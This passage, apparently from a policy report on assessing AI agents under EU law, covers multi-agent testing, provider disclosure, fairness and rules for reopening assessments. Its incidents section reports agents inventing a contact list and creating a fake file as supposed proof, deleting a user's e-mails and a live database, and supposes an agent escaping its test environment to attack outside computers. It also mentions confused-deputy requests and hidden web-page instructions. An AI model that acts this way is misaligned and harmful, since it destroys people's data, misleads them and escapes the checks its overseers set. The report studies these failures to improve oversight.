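A pause for approval also leaves no time to consult the people affected. Nobody will ask the former colleague whether she minds hearing from the hospital, or find out why the nurse kept her illness private. Approval can stop a harm that the reviewer recognises, but before the agent starts, someone has to do the slower work of learning which harms to look for.

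### Testing agents together

An assessment of one agent's permissions can be wrong as soon as the agent works with another. The hospital's office agent may have no access to payroll, while a payroll agent does. If the office agent asks for a nurse's salary, the payroll agent may treat the request as official and answer it. Reid and colleagues call this a "confused deputy" failure. The assessor would have to consider everything an agent can ask other agents to do, as well as what it can do itself. The hospital should make the payroll agent check whether the person behind the request has the right to know.

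Agents also often misunderstand each other. Reid and colleagues cite research in which poor coordination caused about one in three failures of multi-agent systems. In their own example, a contractor asks a chatbot to arrange a trip to Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent without saying where he lives. The booking agent assumes he is an executive at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. A form with a blank field for the departure airport would have prevented the mistake. Both agents stayed within their permissions, so an assessment of either one alone would probably have missed the problem.

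Reid and colleagues recommend assembling all the agents in a closed test environment and making the tests gradually more realistic. Testers should also cause faults on purpose, for example by sending a garbled message or shutting down one agent, and watch whether the other agents contain the fault or spread it. These tests require many trials because the number of possible situations grows very quickly with the number of agents, and each trial has to be repeated since the same starting point can lead to different results. Agents also adapt to one another, so Reid and colleagues still see a wide gap between what such tests cover and what happens in use.

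The hospital cannot test agents that belong to someone else. If a supplier uses its own agent to answer mail, the hospital's agent may negotiate with it even though no one has examined the two together. To deal with this, MSD by default stops agents built into its suppliers' software from acting outside that software. Assessors can at least recommend blocking combinations they cannot test.

### When European law requires an assessment

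The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent is normally an AI system containing a general-purpose model, so the rules for both systems and models apply. *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that Commissioner Virkkunen took a similar view in April, while the AI Office was still assessing the new risks. The Commission describes its thinking about agents as preliminary.

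A hospital must carry out a FRIA only for a high-risk system, so the assessor has to return to the system's intended purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May according to Mayer Brown (2026), includes intended purpose among its general principles of classification. The law firm Arthur Cox highlights the draft's position that human involvement does not affect a system's classification, because it cannot change the system's purpose or area of use.

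This closes a loophole, since the hospital cannot take a recruitment agent out of the high-risk class by having an officer click "approve". By the same reasoning, an office agent presumably would not become high-risk merely because nobody supervises it. An agent that only drafts letters could have the same legal status as one that sends them, deletes files and searches the web, if their makers described both as general office tools.

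The Act's rules on models do take autonomy into account. The Commission says a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when it designates a model as posing systemic risk, and providers of such models must consider how those models behave as agents. The provider can test this behaviour in general (see "Finding hazards from what a model can do"), but it does not know which mailboxes the hospital's agent can open, and the hospital, which does know, may have no duty to write a FRIA about the agent.

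The hospital would be more likely to have to carry out a DPIA, since the ICO confirms that the usual duty applies to agents that create a high risk to people's information. The DPIA would cover the personnel files and the nurse's husband. It would be less likely to cover a wrongly cancelled interview or a deleted rota, because those harms have little to do with how personal data is handled.

### Three agents that went wrong

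Reid and colleagues cite three real incidents against which these methods can be tested. The first took place in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 referred to a nonexistent contact list of 93 people. Another agent, Claude Sonnet, looked for the list and created an empty file with a matching name, which the others took as proof that the list was real. The agents spent four days searching for it, even though people repeatedly told them there was nothing to find.

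In another case, a Meta executive who directs research on making AI do what people intend (alignment) watched her OpenClaw agent delete her e-mails. In a third, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database.

None of these cases would clearly have required a FRIA. Organising an event, tidying an inbox and writing software are not among the Act's sensitive uses, and its duties for deployers do not cover purely personal use. The Replit customer might have had to carry out a DPIA if the database held personal data, but an assessor looking for privacy risks could easily have focused on leaks instead of deletion.

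In two of the cases, the people harmed were easy to identify in advance. One was the executive, who was the agent's only user, and the others were the database's owner and anyone who relied on it. Assessors reviewing the agents' permissions would have found both dangers quickly by checking whether each agent could delete data and whether anyone could restore it. Requiring approval before each deletion might have prevented both losses, if software enforced the requirement.

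The AI Village is a harder case because no single action caused damage, so a reviewer would have had little to refuse. An assessor trying to list the people affected might have started with 93 guests who did not exist. The harm was mostly wasted time, but the same kind of error could matter more in a hospital if an agent invented an allergy and other agents copied it into more files. Using models from different companies did not prevent the error, and only a test of several agents over several days would have had much chance of revealing it.

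Three incidents are a small sample, and Reid and colleagues point out that public reports favour dramatic failures. Deletions are dramatic, and they are also the failures that are easiest to identify by assessing permissions. The method may therefore do better on these cases than it would on a full record of agents' failures.

An agent can also harm outsiders before it has a deployer. Suppose a developer is testing how well its agent finds security flaws, and the agent gets out of the test environment and breaks into another company's computers. No FRIA is due at that stage, and nobody could have named the victim in advance. But the developer could have checked whether the test environment had any route to the internet. If it did, everyone whose computer the agent could reach was at risk, and the developer could have closed the route without knowing who they were.

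## Connecting the assessments and reopening them when something changes

The provider and the deployer of a model each need information from the other to assess risks properly. Both assessments can go out of date when the model or its use changes.

Suppose a public employment service gives its advisers a general AI assistant in January. The assistant runs on another company's model and has no web access. Advisers use it to draft letters, summarise job seekers' files before meetings and suggest training courses. The service answers the six points of a FRIA, whether or not the law requires it to.

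### What each side needs to know

To answer those points well, the service needs the following from the provider:

- known failures, such as a tendency to invent entry requirements for courses, so that advisers know what to check
- the conditions the provider tested and those it did not, because good results on English CVs are weak evidence about CVs in Polish
- limits on use, including whether the terms forbid ranking job seekers and whether any filter enforces this
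- notice of changes, early enough for the service to test a new version before advisers depend on it

The notice should cover changes that leave the model's name the same. For example, a provider can save money through quantization, which means storing the model's numbers less precisely. The quantized model may answer some questions differently, and a customer who sees only the name would not know why.

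The provider needs to hear how people use the model, which harms have occurred and which nearly occurred. Suppose the assistant tells an adviser that a job seeker can turn down an offer without losing his benefit, and she notices the mistake before passing it on. Nobody is harmed, so she sees no reason to report it. If forty employment services each have one such near miss a year, none of them will see a pattern, but a provider that received all forty reports might find the cause.

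The EU's code of practice requires signatories to tell users and downstream companies how to report serious incidents directly. Samwald and colleagues also treat near misses as a possible reason to reassess a model, but largely leave providers to choose how to find out about them. They warn that information about the lead-up to an incident is often scattered, and may be lost or overwritten before the provider hears about it. When an adviser catches a serious mistake, the employment service should therefore record the request, the answer, the date and the model version. It can leave the job seeker's name out of the report.

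### How much providers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on their disclosure of 100 kinds of information about their main models. The average was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. The fall is partly due to changes in many of the index's questions, but some companies also stopped disclosing information. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

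Scores ranged from 14, for xAI and Midjourney, to 95, for IBM. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored higher than those that sell to consumers, which is mildly encouraging for an employment service. The subjects companies disclosed least about included how people use the models after release and what effects this has. The index also covers change logs, procedures for retiring old versions, and misuse incidents, all of which a deployer would want to know about.

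Companies were more willing to publish test results, but they usually didn't give enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. If the questions were in a model's training data, a high score may reflect memorization instead of ability, and the employment service cannot tell which.

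Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, looked more closely at reporting on subjects such as bias, privacy, environmental costs, and whether a model works worse for some groups. They read the reports that developers published with 186 models, and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely by outsiders. For each subject, they gave a report 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for results with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the evaluation. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

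Part of this gap comes from how the study found its sources. A developer's report scored 0 for every subject it omitted, whereas the outside studies were included because they covered these subjects. The developers' average is still low, which means that a typical report omits some subjects and gives few details on others. Reporting on whether models work worse for some groups, the subject that matters most to the employment service, averaged 1.33 for Google, 1.18 for OpenAI and 0.67 for Anthropic.

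Reporting on bias has also declined. Meta published detailed bias evaluations with Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned bias only vaguely with its most recent model in the study. The decline has been uneven, however, as the average score for bias reporting rose from 0.32 for the 22 models released in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.09 for the 11 released in the third.

Ten interviews with developers suggest why. One said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said companies had stopped reporting environmental impacts because they didn't want to look bad. If the first developer is right, large customers have some influence, because asking for bias test results before they sign a contract can make those tests affect sales.

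Reuel and colleagues note that they checked whether developers reported evaluations but did not assess whether the evaluations were sound, and that their interview sample was small. They also left out joint evaluations with bodies such as METR because these dealt with other subjects, such as biological weapons. The low scores therefore do not measure how well developers report on catastrophic hazards. Outside evaluators cannot supply all the missing information, because they mostly study popular models and cannot find out what a provider paid its data workers unless someone tells them.

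### Why the provider cannot test fairness alone

A provider could test its model thoroughly for bias and still be unable to promise that the employment service will treat job seekers fairly. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, argue that fairness depends on the setting, and a general-purpose model has no particular setting. They therefore reject fixed targets for a model's results, such as a rule that it must select one group at least 80% as often as another. They want the law to specify instead what each organisation must find out and disclose.

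One of their examples shows why removing bias from the model is not a general solution. American property deeds used to contain clauses that barred people of certain races from buying or living in a house. A model can help find these clauses. Racist language could be a fault in a chatbot, but a version of the model that avoids it entirely may no longer be able to do this work.

Under this scheme, providers would disclose which organisations they supply and pay for research into how their choices of data and training affect fairness later on. Deployers would disclose who their users are, what they use the system for and how it adapts to each person. They would also do much of the testing, before and after launch, with invented and real cases. Raman, Shen and colleagues want outsiders to test the systems too, since many harms go unreported.

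A list of customers would help officials detect errors that build up across many uses. If five employers rejected the same nurse, the list could show an official that they all used the same model. Providers may object that their customers are a trade secret, and the proposal allows for disclosure to regulators or auditors only. Information about users needs similar care. To test whether its assistant fails refugees, the employment service would have to record who is a refugee, and that record could endanger people if it leaked or reached the immigration police.

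The division of labour is based on the claim that researchers do not yet know how far products inherit a model's bias. This uncertainty matters less when a deployer uses the model almost unchanged, as the employment service does, because there is little to alter the model's bias before it reaches the adviser. The provider should at least publish what it knows about the model's biases, and the service should check whether they affect job seekers.

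### Rules for reopening an assessment

Article 27 requires deployers to update a FRIA when any of the six points changes or goes out of date, but this depends on the deployer noticing. The points do not include the name of the underlying model, so a provider could replace the model and the descriptions of the process, the period of use and the people affected would still look correct. The risks under point (d) might be quite different, but a deployer that had not heard of the replacement would have no reason to think so.

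The code of practice is more specific about what providers must watch for. Under Measure 1.2, a signatory runs lighter tests throughout a model's life, at points it chooses in advance, such as after a set time or when more people get access. It must carry out a full assessment at least before release, and again if its reasons for considering the risks acceptable have been seriously weakened. Samwald and colleagues give five examples in Measure 7.6:

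- A condition that the provider had itself named as ending its justification has come true.
- The model's abilities or tendencies have changed materially, for example through further training or access to more tools.
- People use the model, or build it into products, in materially different ways.
- This model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or near miss.
- New findings suggest that the earlier tests were misleading, or much better tests have become available.

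If the provider changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change to customers. In other cases, it must finish within a "reasonable" time. For its most capable models, it must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, unless, for example, the model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month. Measure 1.3 also requires the provider to review its general safety policy every 12 months, or sooner if something such as a serious incident casts doubt on the policy.

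These rules are better than Article 27's because they name events instead of relying on someone's general impression. But the provider decides whether a change is "material", and under the code the updated report goes to the AI Office, not to deployers. The Act separately requires model providers to give documentation to companies that build the model into their systems. If the employment service bought its assistant from such a company, it would still depend on that company to tell it about the change.

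A contract can fill some of this gap. The service could ask for 60 days' notice of a new model, access to it during that time, and the right to keep the old one if the new one fails its tests. A small school would have trouble getting these terms alone, but a central purchasing body could negotiate them for many schools.

### The employment service from January to June

In January the service tests the assistant on 500 old files with the names removed. Experienced advisers judge the training courses it suggests and find an unsuitable one in 50 files, or 10%. The rate is the same for the 100 job seekers who wrote in their second language as for the other 400. The service enters these figures under point (d).

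In March the provider replaces the model and correctly announces that the new one is more accurate. On the same 500 files, the number of unsuitable suggestions falls to 36, or 7.2%. But among the 100 people who wrote in their second language, it rises from 10 to 20, while among the other 400 it falls from 40 to 16. With only 100 such files, chance could explain some of the rise, so the service should test more of them. Until it has the results, advisers should choose courses for this group without the assistant.

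In June someone switches on web access. The assistant can now look for current vacancies and courses, but it can also search for a job seeker by name, send details from his file to a search engine, and read pages that contain false information or hidden instructions.

| Point | After the new model in March | After web access in June |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Process | Still holds if advisers use the assistant for the same tasks | No longer holds, because the assistant sends searches outside the service |
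| (b) Period and frequency | Holds unless advisers start to use it more | Needs checking, since one request may now lead to many searches |
| (c) People affected | Still holds | Incomplete, because the assistant may find relatives or former employers |
| (d) Risks of harm | The measured error rates no longer hold | Must include leaks, false web pages and hidden instructions |
| (e) Human oversight | Weaker, because advisers know the old model's typical mistakes | Weaker unless advisers check the web pages behind an answer |
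| (f) If something goes wrong | Fails if the plan was to return to a model that no longer exists | The service can switch off web access but cannot take back searches |

The provider knows about the change in March. The service's IT department may get an e-mail about it, but the assessor probably works in another department and may never see it. Advisers might notice that the letters sound different, but none of them could tell from a few meetings that suggestions had become worse for one group. The service must repeat its January test to find this out. If the experienced advisers need two minutes per file, 500 files take about 17 hours, so a national service could repeat the test for every new model. It should also tell advisers about any new kinds of mistake.

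In June, whoever switched on the feature knows about the change, perhaps the service's own IT administrator or a supplier that turned it on for all customers. The assessor must rewrite points (a), (c) and (d), check the other three, and reopen the DPIA because personal data may now leave the service. She could ask the assistant about 50 invented job seekers and record what it searches for, then put a hidden instruction on a test page and see whether the assistant follows it. She should also repeat the test on the 500 files, since web pages may change which courses the assistant suggests.

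If the provider has signed the code and the March model is in the systemic-risk class, the provider must complete a full assessment before releasing it. But in June the provider may have nothing to do, because it may already have tested the model with web access months earlier. Web access is new only to the employment service, so nobody else is likely to start the review.

### Yearly reviews and yearly releases

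If the service reviews its assessment only once a year, it will discover the new model ten months late and the web access seven months late. By then thousands of job seekers may have received advice from a version of the system that no one had assessed.

The release dates of Meta's Llama models suggest how often this could happen. Reuel and colleagues list three releases in 2024: Llama 3 in April, Llama 3.2 in September and Llama 3.3 in December. A deployer that adopted each one immediately and reviewed its assessment every January would have used Llama 3 for about five months and Llama 3.2 for about three without assessing either, because the review would have covered only Llama 3.3.

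Deployers who run a downloadable model such as Llama on their own computers do not have to adopt every release. They can keep the old version, test the new one first, and decide when to switch. Customers who use a model on the provider's computers have less control, because the provider can withdraw the old version. But an old copy does not receive the provider's later corrections, so keeping it for years also carries risks.

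Yearly reviews are still useful for catching slow changes that nobody announces. Over a year, advisers might start asking the assistant whether a job seeker has broken the rules and should lose his benefit. Each adviser may see this as a small extension of summarising files, but it changes the system's purpose and the harm it can do. A review that samples recent conversations would have a good chance of finding this use if it had become common. The service therefore needs a fixed date for reviews as well as a list of events that trigger an earlier one.

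### Signs that an assessment claims too much

A reviewer, such as an official at the market surveillance authority, can often recognise an overconfident assessment without testing the system.

| What the assessment contains | What the reviewer should ask for |
|---|---|
| "Purpose: general assistance" | The main uses, whom each one affects, and which uses the organisation forbids |
| "Catastrophic misuse: not applicable" | The provider's evidence, or an admission that the deployer has not assessed this |
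| "The provider tests for bias" | The groups, languages and tasks in the tests, and the results |
| "No incidents so far" | How people can report one, and how many conversations somebody has checked |
| Test results without a model version or date | Proof that the tests used the version now in service |
| "Next review: January" | The events that would lead to an earlier review, and who would hear of them |

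"Not applicable" is the most misleading of these entries because it can mean two things. The employment service may mean that its advisers are unlikely to use the assistant to make a weapon, which is reasonable. But a reader could take it to mean that the model cannot help anyone make one, and the service has no evidence for that. It would be more accurate to write that the service has not tested the model for this risk, and to name the provider's report and the model version it covers. If the provider has published no report, the entry should be "unknown".

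The entry about bias would score only 1 on the scale that Reuel and colleagues used, because it mentions an evaluation without giving any results. Deployers often copy such a sentence from the provider's website, so two documents appear to contain evidence when neither does.

Providers can also claim too much. If a provider describes its assistant as "safe for recruitment", the reviewer should ask whether the provider tested it with real recruiters or only on multiple-choice questions.

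A reviewer with little time can start by checking whether the provider has changed the model since the latest tests. In the employment service's case, an assessment whose latest tests are from January would fail this check in March, even if the rest were well written.
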